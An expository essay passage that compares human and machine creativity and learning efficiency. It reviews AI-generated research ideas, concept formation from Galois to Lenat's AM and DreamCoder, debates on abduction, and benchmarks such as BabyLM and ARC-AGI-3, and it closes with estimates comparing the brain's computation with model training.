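A reviewer who reads a proposal has to guess whether it will work. In the sequel, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas and wrote up the results, and reviewers scored the finished projects. The scores of the model's ideas fell much further. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

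| Measure | Model's ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the model's scored higher than people's on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, people's ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The experiment showed that the model's advantage disappeared, but not that people's ideas were better.

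Part of the fall may come from how the system chose its ideas. It generated about 4,000 for each topic and used a ranking tournament to pick the most promising. The most impressive of thousands of proposals tend to include some that only look excellent, along with some that are. People also select among their ideas, but from far fewer. FunSearch avoids this problem because it runs every program before deciding whether to keep it. The equivalent for research would be a loop in which the results of experiments improve the next ideas, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes as still an open problem.

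A language model is a poor substitute scorer. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by models focus on technical correctness, with less attention to novelty than in experts' reviews.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are much stronger, so we can't infer much from these scores about how good a current model's ideas are. The lesson about judging ideas before anyone has tried them is less likely to go out of date.

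### Many answers, few ideas

Si and colleagues' system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were different from one another. Repetition makes a search much less likely to find a good idea. If one idea in a thousand is good, a list of 4,000 different ideas has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one good idea, while a list of 200 has only an 18 per cent chance.

Word tests show the same weakness. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and a program measures how far apart the meanings are. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2024) compared several models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model. A single list from GPT-4 looks original, but the same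 words recur across its lists. About 70 per cent of them included "microscope", while the most common word among people appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of theirs.

Asking several different models for ideas adds less variety than one might hope. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave a range of models standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers resembled one another far more than people's did. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reports the same for open-ended requests. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The models come from different companies, but they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training afterwards.

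A community of mathematicians has an advantage over any one member because its members know different things and try different approaches, so they are less likely to fail in the same ways. Designers can give machines some of this variety. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced more diverse word lists when they raised the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. It regularly replaces the weakest populations with copies of the best programs from the others.

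## How new concepts and analogies are formed

If the right idea depends on a concept that nobody has defined, even a varied list of ideas won't contain it. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2025) summarises Boden's three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins existing ideas, as in a poem that compares time to a river. Exploratory creativity extends an existing framework, as when a chess player finds a new opening. Transformational creativity radically changes the framework, so people can have ideas that would have made no sense before.

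FunSearch and AlphaEvolve combine and explore. If people have a special procedure for creativity, it probably has to do with transformation.

### Did Galois create a new kind of object?

In 1824 Niels Abel showed that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can be solved this way, but nobody knew how to tell which. Évariste Galois found a way to tell by studying how an equation's solutions can be rearranged.

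The equation x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. There are 24 ways to rearrange four things, but most of them turn some true statement about these solutions into a false one. For example, √2 × √2 = 2 becomes false if √3 replaces √2. Only four rearrangements avoid this: swap √2 with −√2, swap √3 with −√3, do both, or do neither. Doing any two of these in a row has the same effect as one of the four, which is the main thing that makes them a group. Galois showed that an equation can be solved using roots exactly when its group breaks down into simple enough pieces. The group of a typical fifth-degree equation has 120 rearrangements and doesn't break down this way, so the equation can't be solved using roots.

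Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, treats Galois's groups as a new kind of object. However, Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied rearrangements of solutions to equations some sixty years earlier, and a single sentence in the vocabulary of the time could define a group. In that sense, the concept combined known parts. Gangloff accepts that every new definition is built from existing ones, but suggests that a genuinely new concept is typically short and leads to results that nobody could prove before, so we can recognise it only in hindsight.

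"Could prove" is too strong for a definition, because a definition is only an abbreviation. Replacing the word "group" with its definition throughout a proof gives a longer proof of the same theorem. The definition helps by making the proof short enough to find. New axioms can change which theorems are provable. For example, replacing Euclid's parallel postulate can produce a geometry with theorems that contradict Euclid's. Boden's boundary is therefore a matter of degree for definitions, though it can be a difference in kind for axioms.

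The difference in degree can be very large. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) uses the familiar puzzle of covering a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed. Each failed attempt reveals almost nothing about whether another would succeed. But counting colours proves that the task is impossible. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

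Asvin G. calls colour an explicit concept in the domino problem because it adds a new move (count the colours) to the solver's language. An implicit concept only changes which of the existing moves look promising, as AlphaGo's training did. He argues that no improvement in choosing where to put dominoes could replace the concept of colour.

Results from logic partly support him. With resolution, the method behind standard logic solvers, proofs for this puzzle grow exponentially with the size of the board. Far shorter proofs exist if the solver may introduce new symbols as abbreviations. But Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere (2019) found another short proof that doesn't use colours and is easier for a computer to find. It needs a stronger rule of inference, which lets the solver ignore some arrangements when others would do just as well. So the solver needed more than better guesses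 about dominoes, but it didn't need the human idea of using colours.

### Analogy as a source of concepts

One way to get a concept is to borrow its structure from somewhere else. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of how this works, called structure mapping. Her standard example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system:

1. Describe the solar system by its objects, their properties and the relations between them. The sun is hot and yellow. It is heavier than a planet and attracts it, and the planet revolves around it.
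2. Match the sun to the nucleus and the planet to an electron.
3. Drop the properties. Nobody concludes that a nucleus is yellow.
4. Keep the relations, especially those that belong to a larger system. Attraction and the difference in mass explain why the planet revolves, so they are more useful than an isolated fact, such as that the sun is hotter than the planet.
5. Transfer what is missing. If we didn't know how electrons move, the analogy would suggest that they revolve around the nucleus.

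The suggestion can be wrong, as this one is in modern physics, so the result still needs testing.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, with David Chalmers and Robert French, objected that people had already picked out the relevant relations in the descriptions given to programs based on this theory, so the programs only had to match them. Hofstadter thinks the harder part is seeing a situation in the right terms, and he regards analogy as the core of all thinking, including the everyday use of concepts. For example, a child who calls one woman "Mummy" extends the concept by analogy when she learns that other children have mummies too.

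Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built a program, Copycat, that has to find its own description of a problem. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, it must work out what *xyz* should change to. The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but *z* has none. Copycat usually answers *xyd*. Occasionally it detects that *xyz* is at the end of the alphabet as *abc* is at the start. It then reads the string from the right, replaces "successor" with "predecessor", and answers *wyz*. It runs many small processes with some randomness, and each partial description affects which concepts it tries next. Hofstadter's theory therefore describes a special way of searching, in which the solver changes its description of the problem as it goes.

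Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu (2023) found that GPT-3, an early language model, matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles like these. When Martha Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet, the scores of GPT models fell much further than people's. These models are now several generations old, but the 2023 result already showed that a program can learn to solve many such puzzles without having Gentner's or Hofstadter's procedure built in.

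### A program that arrived at prime numbers

Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he described in his 1976 doctoral thesis, started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as set, list and union, and about 250 heuristics for making new ones. It had no numbers. It kept a list of possible tasks, ranked by how interesting they promised to be, and worked on the best. It reached prime numbers like this:

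1. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal. It loosened the test and got one for whether two lists had the same length. Lists of the same length could then stand for a number.
2. Operations on lists led to addition and multiplication.
3. One heuristic recommended looking at the inverse of an interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication gave AM the divisors of a number.
4. Another heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes.

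AM then found that numbers with three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, are the squares of primes, which made primes look more interesting. It went on to conjecture that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It couldn't prove anything, and after this impressive start it found little else of value.

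In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM first succeeded and then stalled. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language whose design came from the mathematical theory of functions, and made new concepts by changing these programs slightly. For example, the test for equal lists was roughly "the first items match, and the rest of the lists are equal". Without the part about the first items, it tests only for equal length. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produced sensible mathematics because Lisp was already close to mathematics. As AM moved on to number theory, its definitions got longer and small changes mostly produced nonsense. Its heuristics, which Lenat had written for sets, also became less useful.

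In terms of Levin's universal search, Lisp gave the first few useful concepts very short descriptions. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) also pointed out that the published accounts of AM didn't fully match the program, so it was hard to tell how much its discoveries owed to code written for particular steps. Still, AM shows that a program can produce concepts its programmer did not supply, even if mathematicians already knew them.

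A later program, DreamCoder, overcame part of AM's difficulty by adding operations to its own programming language. Kevin Ellis and colleagues (2021) gave it some basic operations and a set of tasks. It solved easy tasks, looked for pieces that recurred in its solutions, and turned a piece into a new operation if that made the solutions shorter overall. It learned to sort a list of numbers after inventing an operation for finding the nth largest. Without its invented operations, searching for the same program would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. DreamCoder forms concepts by a general method, though so far on small problems. Asvin G. suggests a similar method for proofs, which would extract recurring structures and define them.

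### The leap to new axioms

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that current language models lack what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, thinks machines have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't make the abductive "jump" to new axioms.

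Zahavy's example is general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and he concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Newton's theory had only one known anomaly at the time, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, so a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory if it were given Einstein's assumptions, but he argues that it would need simulated physical experience, such as cutting a lift's cable, to find those assumptions itself.

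Like Deutsch, Zahavy denies that explanations come from summarising observations. But Einstein had other signs that something was wrong with Newton's theory. In that theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, and Zahavy accepts that a machine could plausibly detect contradictions of this sort. Experiments had also shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence, so a learner that prefers short explanations had a reason to look for a better one. Zahavy replies that theories look simple only once they are finished, and that such a learner might have settled for the extra planet. That is plausible, but the learner's problem would then be that its search doesn't look far enough ahead.

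Physical experience may not be necessary either. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) report that two other critics have questioned this part of the argument, and add the example of Max Planck, who did not imagine any bodily experience when he proposed in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts. They still think machines lack a physical mechanism that makes the consequences of errors serious enough to force a revision. Zahavy restricts his proposal to the physical sciences and remarks only briefly on mathematics.

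### Gangloff's case against search

Starting from that remark, Gangloff identifies four ways mathematics has gained concepts. For most of them, he separates a part that current systems can do from a part they can't.

| Source of new concepts | Example | Within reach of current systems | Out of reach, according to Gangloff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising a practice | Turing turned a clerk following rules into an abstract machine | Judging a proposed formalisation by what follows from it | Choosing which practice to formalise |
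| Borrowing from science | Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai used entropy, a quantity from physics, to tell abstract systems apart | Little, until machines have good models of the physical world | Noticing that a physical quantity is worth borrowing |
| Working on a hard problem | Galois's groups | Finding examples and counterexamples | A theory that reorganises the subject |
| Connecting distant fields | A network found a correlation between two descriptions of knots, and a theorem by mathematicians explained it | Noticing links between quantities that are already computable | Building the link when none exists |

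The pattern in the table is that search needs a fixed type of candidate. FunSearch looks for sets of grid points, or programs that produce them, because people specified that it should. Galois had to introduce a type of object that wasn't in the question. Gangloff concludes that these systems could never find some mathematics, however long they searched, because more search would cover the old type more thoroughly without reaching a new one.

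He calls his account of how these systems work a conjecture. His main evidence is that almost every headline result from systems that choose what to search for has been an example or counterexample. But people gave those systems problems that came with a scorer, and a scorer can easily check an example. These results don't show what the systems would do if someone asked them for a definition and had a good way to judge it. Galois's achievement is also a very high standard, since very few published theorems involve a new concept of that importance.

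The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. A group is outside the type "a set of grid points" but inside the type "anything one can define in Lean". AM searched the broad type of concepts it could write as Lisp programs, and it found numbers, which Lenat had not listed. A language model can also write down a definition and use it a page later, even though its weights are fixed after training. The claim that certain concepts are unreachable doesn't hold for a type this broad. The remaining practical problem is that there are far too many possible definitions and no quick test of which are worth having.

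One of Gangloff's examples shows that the boundary is hard to apply. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey supposed that Fermat's Last Theorem was false, so that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some whole numbers, and considered the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ). Kenneth Ribet then proved that such a curve would violate a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Wiles later used this result to prove the theorem. Gangloff counts Frey's curve as a new object that no search could have reached, because there was no space of candidates to search until Frey built one. But the curve, though a brilliant choice, was a new example of an elliptic curve, a type of object mathematicians had studied for a long time.

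### What would settle it

Gangloff considers the objection that machines only need more computation, better search or more AlphaProof-style training. He answers that supporting this objection would take a case where scaled-up search alone produced a genuinely new basic concept, and in August 2026 he knew of none. He calls his view a bet that "loses the moment a system proposes a new category of object" whose consequences later prove its worth.

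Aschieri makes a similar argument in *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, using three long-standing conjectures that AI systems settled in 2026. In his view, none of the solutions introduced a general insight or an unfamiliar technique. One solution connected geometry with algebraic number theory in an unexpected way, but mathematicians already knew of the connection. He attributes this to how developers train the systems. If a model spends 10,000 steps on new definitions before it proves anything, a reward for solving the problem gives it no credit for those definitions.

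Aschieri's history of linear algebra suggests a way around this. It took about two centuries to get from grids of coefficients to the modern definition of a vector space, through many people's notation, partial results and simplifications. If an apparent leap is the sum of many small, useful steps, a system could earn rewards along the way, as DreamCoder does when a new operation shortens its programs. Aschieri also thinks it may be enough to let models work for weeks or months, much as doctoral students have their first deep ideas after years of set problems. He expects to know by the end of 2027 whether it is.

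A machine proof of an old conjecture, even a famous one, therefore doesn't refute Gangloff. The relevant evidence would be a short definition from a machine that others go on to use for different theorems. Such reuse can take years, so results from the last months of 2026 are hard to judge this soon. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper on equations wasn't published until 1846. Reuse could happen much faster now, since machines can try a new definition on thousands of problems, but somebody would have to check that the resulting proofs depended on the definition.

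### Attempts to measure it

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one part of Zahavy's jump, which is giving up a natural answer when the rules exclude it. In their simplest problem, the solver has to describe a hidden set that lies between two known single points. The natural answer is a set with one element, but the researchers add rules that exclude it. The set may have at most three elements, and some operation on it must move at least one element, undo itself when repeated, and keep the element linked to the known points in place. The only answer is a set of three elements, in which the operation swaps the other two.

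Without the extra rules, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the rules, the models found the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials, including on longer problems of the same kind. So these models don't just default to the obvious answer. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the rules and the form of the answer, while Einstein had to find both.

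*ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) sets a harder task. Each problem gives a law that an operation must obey for all inputs, as subtraction obeys x − (x − y) = y. The solver must either construct a set of at least two elements with an operation that obeys the law, or prove that none exists. Xie and colleagues chose laws that have no finite examples, so any example must be infinite. Infinite sets allow functions that finite ones don't. For example, doubling the whole numbers never gives the same result twice, yet it misses every odd number. A function from a finite set to itself that never repeats a result must reach every element.

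Eight configurations of leading automated provers, given 30 seconds each, settled 2.2 per cent of 4,141 laws. With twenty times as much time, the provers settled another 23 laws, or 0.6 per cent, all by proving that no example exists. Xie and colleagues conclude that the provers are held back by a missing method rather than a lack of computing power.

That conclusion goes too far, because small gains are to be expected. If a search has ten options at each step, twenty times as much computing lets it go only about 1.3 steps deeper. The 4,141 laws were also what remained of a set of 7,483 after provers had settled 3,342 during screening. In total, provers settled about 46 per cent of the full set. They constructed infinite examples for 266 laws and settled a case that an earlier research project had left open. Standard search can sometimes build an infinite structure that meets given requirements,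 though it fails on most of the remaining laws.

The language models did worse. On 63 easy laws, which ordinary search settles in under five seconds, OpenAI's o3 found valid proofs for six, or nine with hints. A second run reproduced only one of the nine. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini found none. Most failed proofs contained steps that misapplied the law, which shows a lack of accuracy rather than creativity. The models also attempted 25 of the laws that the provers could not settle, and none succeeded. In 23 of these cases, o3 proposed conditions so strict that only a one-element set could meet them. All three models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. There are also no human scores for comparison.

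New concepts often start with a good question. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) used language models to generate 665 problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One model proposed problems and another criticised them until they passed. Chen and Jiang report that many of the problems were unknown to experts and worth studying, though they admit that the problems are "not so exciting". They don't say how many were new and worthwhile or describe how the experts judged them.

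One of the two printed problems concerns exotic spheres, which have the overall shape of a sphere but a different notion of smoothness. It asks whether an exotic sphere can be the "soul", or compact core, of a larger space that has no negative curvature. Part of the answer has been available since 1974, when Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found an exotic sphere without negative curvature. Combining that sphere with a straight line, as a circle and a line make a cylinder, gives a space whose soul is the sphere. The problem also asks about spaces that twist around the sphere, which this construction doesn't answer. The example shows that a question can look new and deep to both a model and its human checkers even when part of it is easy.

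The best evidence that a machine has formed concepts people lacked comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of the program choose better moves in new positions, and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, and all four did better on new positions after studying AlphaZero's moves.

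With only four players, practice or chance could explain some of the improvement. Still, AlphaZero had learned these concepts through ordinary self-play, and at least some of them seem to be teachable. They are implicit concepts in Asvin G.'s sense, since they change which moves look good without changing the rules of chess. The grandmasters learned them from examples, without definitions, but a mathematician would have to define such a concept to use it in a proof.

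## How much experience and computation people and machines need

The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study improved after studying a small set of AlphaZero's moves, although AlphaZero had needed millions of games to acquire the same concepts. The grandmasters had better sample efficiency, meaning they needed less experience to reach a given level of skill. Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, notes that statistical learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples, while people learn a new concept from one or a few. This difference is the main behavioural evidence that people have special procedures. But the grandmasters had played chess for most of their lives, and a fast learner may be fast because of earlier experience rather than a better way of learning.

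### A child's ration of words

By early adolescence, a child in the United States has typically encountered fewer than 100 million words, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). At 150 words a minute, that is about 15 months of non-stop speech. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on as many as 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 150 tokens a minute, reading them aloud would take roughly 190,000 years.

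The ratio of 150,000 to one exaggerates the difference, because Llama 3 learned much more than a child does. Its training text included dozens of languages, and 17 per cent of it was computer code. A fairer test is to give a machine as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, do this by training a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard text is mostly conversation, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, and the current rules let a model go through it about ten times.

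Language models can learn grammar from surprisingly little text. In the first BabyLM Challenge, the best models came within a few percentage points of people at judging whether sentences were grammatical. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 2025 entries did about as well on such a test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

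These results bear on Chomsky's argument that children must be born with a preference for the right kind of grammar, because the sentences they hear fit many possible grammars. Wilcox and colleagues reply that if a network with no built-in knowledge of language learns the grammar from a similar amount of text, such a preference isn't strictly necessary. That doesn't prove that children lack one. The networks' task was also easier in one respect, because their text was already divided into words, while children have to find the words in continuous sound.

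Other abilities have proved harder to learn from so little text. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the highest score in the 100-million-word category was 59.54 per cent when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared. Models trained on this much text are also much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks an unwritten rule of conversation, such as staying relevant. In 2025, no new entry in the category outscored the organisers' best baseline, which used the previous year's winning method.

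Charpentier and colleagues also wanted to test whether these models could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, as large language models do, but found that the models could not do this reliably. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If that is right, networks of the usual kind need a lot of training data before they can learn a new task from a few examples.

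Children may do better because they see things and talk to people. The BabyLM challenge has let entrants add captioned pictures or feedback from a larger model acting as a teacher. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry with a teacher beat the best text-only models. But few teams tried, and captioned pictures provide much less than a child's experience. Sight can't be essential, though, since Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind at about the age of one, became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711.

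### Concepts as short programs

Program induction is a more specific proposal about how people learn from so little. It treats a concept as a short program and learning as a search for a program that explains the examples. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied it to handwriting in 2015. They showed people one drawing of a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same letter among 20 new drawings.

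Their computer model represented each letter as drawing instructions that specified the strokes, the parts of each stroke, and where each stroke starts in relation to the others. Given one picture, the model searched for instructions that could plausibly have produced it. It then checked which of the new drawings the same instructions could have produced with small variations. It made mistakes 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent for the best neural network tested.

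The model's designers had built in the assumption that letters consist of strokes, and the model had already learned from 30 other alphabets what strokes usually look like. People who have learned to write also know both things. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a simpler explanation of fast visual learning, in which people build on visual features they already have by making quick adjustments. When researchers tested this idea with convolutional networks, people still learned faster than the networks from fewer than ten examples.

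The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, which is a serious difficulty for program induction. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) examined one way around this. They tested about 390 people on 100 hidden rules for turning one list of numbers into another. On each trial, participants saw a list, typed their prediction and then saw the correct answer.

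One rule repeats each number, turning 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7, and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another takes the third, second and first numbers, inserts a 4, and adds the fifth and seventh, turning 7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6 into 0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3. About half of the participants never worked that one out. For 54 of the 100 rules, at least half of the participants were answering correctly and consistently within eight trials. Programming experience made little difference.

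Rule and colleagues' model, MPL, searches for ways to revise a program instead of assembling the finished program piece by piece. It can find the doubling rule like this:

1. Store the examples as a program that only repeats them: for 1, 3, 9, 7, answer 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7.
2. Split off the first number. The 1 becomes 1, 1, and the rest of the answer is whatever the rule gives for 3, 9, 7. Do the same with the 3, and so on.
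3. Compare the resulting statements and put a variable wherever they differ. This gives the general rule: write x twice, then apply the rule to the rest of the list.

Each of these steps is a single instruction in MPL's language, so a short series of instructions produces a much more complicated program. In terms of Levin's universal search, the revising instructions shorten the description that the search must find.

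The researchers compared MPL with Fleet, a model that searches the same set of programs without revising instructions. With 500,000 search steps per trial, both models learned about as well as people. With 5,000 steps, Fleet's success rate fell sharply, while MPL's was still at least 84 per cent of what it had been with 500,000. On average, MPL found better explanations after 5,000 steps than Fleet did after five million.

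People can't be taking many mental steps either. Their median response time was 14.7 seconds, and a quarter of responses took more than 29.5 seconds. If each step takes between half a second and a second, a 29.5-second response leaves time for only about 30 to 60 steps. When Rule and colleagues limited MPL to 50 steps per trial, or even 20, it still performed within the human range.

This is good evidence that a special procedure can greatly reduce the search needed, and that people may use something like it. But Rule and colleagues wrote the revising instructions by hand and chose most of the 100 rules to suit those instructions. MPL failed every trial on 12 rules, including adding up a list, reversing it and finding its largest number. People were right well over half the time on those three. Eleven of the 12 needed a kind of repetition for which MPL had no instruction. If people do learn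 by revising programs, they must have many more such instructions, and the experiment can't show whether they are born with them.

### Practice at learning

Training can give a network shortcuts for learning. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the human ability to recombine familiar parts. For example, a child who learns the word "skip" immediately understands "skip backwards". Lake and Baroni tested this ability in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a small invented language that describes rows of coloured circles.

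In this language, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. Participants had to work out these meanings from 14 examples and then interpret new combinations, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which is blue, green, red, green. The 25 people in the analysis answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time.

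Lake and Baroni then took a standard network with only 1.4 million parameters and trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated language. They froze the network and gave it the same 14 examples as the people, and it answered correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. Its mistakes also resembled people's, though this is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in the training.

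So an ordinary network can learn a new language of this kind from 14 examples if it has practised on 100,000 others. Nobody gave it symbolic rules or a procedure for searching through programs. Training on many tasks to get better at learning new ones is called meta-learning.

However, the network's skill was narrow. On a separate benchmark, a similarly trained network failed every time it needed to give longer answers than those in its training. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that meta-learning alone won't prepare a standard network for tasks unlike the ones it has practised. Their participants had years of experience with real languages, but presumably none with 100,000 artificial ones. A better test of fast learning would use tasks that neither people nor machines could have practised.

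### Games without instructions

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose in 2019. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The tasks assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) found that people solved about 64 per cent of the public evaluation tasks on average. On another set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent, while the company's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent in December 2024, and 88 per cent when it used far more computing.

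ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The test also measures action efficiency, or how many actions a player needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is 40, a program that finishes in 20 actions has needed half as much experience of the game as the median person, and one that takes 400 has probably tried things almost blindly. Computation between actions isn't counted, so this is a measure of sample efficiency only.

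GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.16 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model.

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. The scores below are for different reasoning-effort settings.

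| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting than it did at the highest without the adapter. This is most likely because Astra could work out the games but kept losing its earlier work. A person who forgot everything after each turn except a page of notes would also do badly. Sol had the same problem, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement from retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the company's harness.

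The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model uses the same harness. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember their own reasoning.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer per level on average. People therefore no longer have an advantage in sample efficiency on unfamiliar games of this type. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of machines in action efficiency. But the games have fixed goals and completely predictable rules, and ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

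Astra's method also resembled program induction. Astra recorded its plans and the state of each game in its own compact, algebra-like shorthand. In a third harness that let it run code, it wrote programs that simulated the games, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. If a general learner can pick up this method from training, as Astra apparently did, the success of program induction doesn't imply that people are born with it.

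### What a lifetime of thinking adds up to

Astra needed few actions in these games, but only after an enormous amount of training. A person's earlier learning also takes a lot of computation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how powerful a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, imitating all of them takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

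Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations a second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it would take more than 10^21 below 10 per cent, but stresses that the science is far from settled. His figures describe what would be enough for a computer, which could be more or less than the amount of computation the brain itself does.

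Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second, a 30-year-old's brain has done the equivalent of 10^24 operations. Carlsmith's range gives 10^22 to 10^26. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about 36 times the 10^24 estimate for the brain, a far smaller gap than the one in words.

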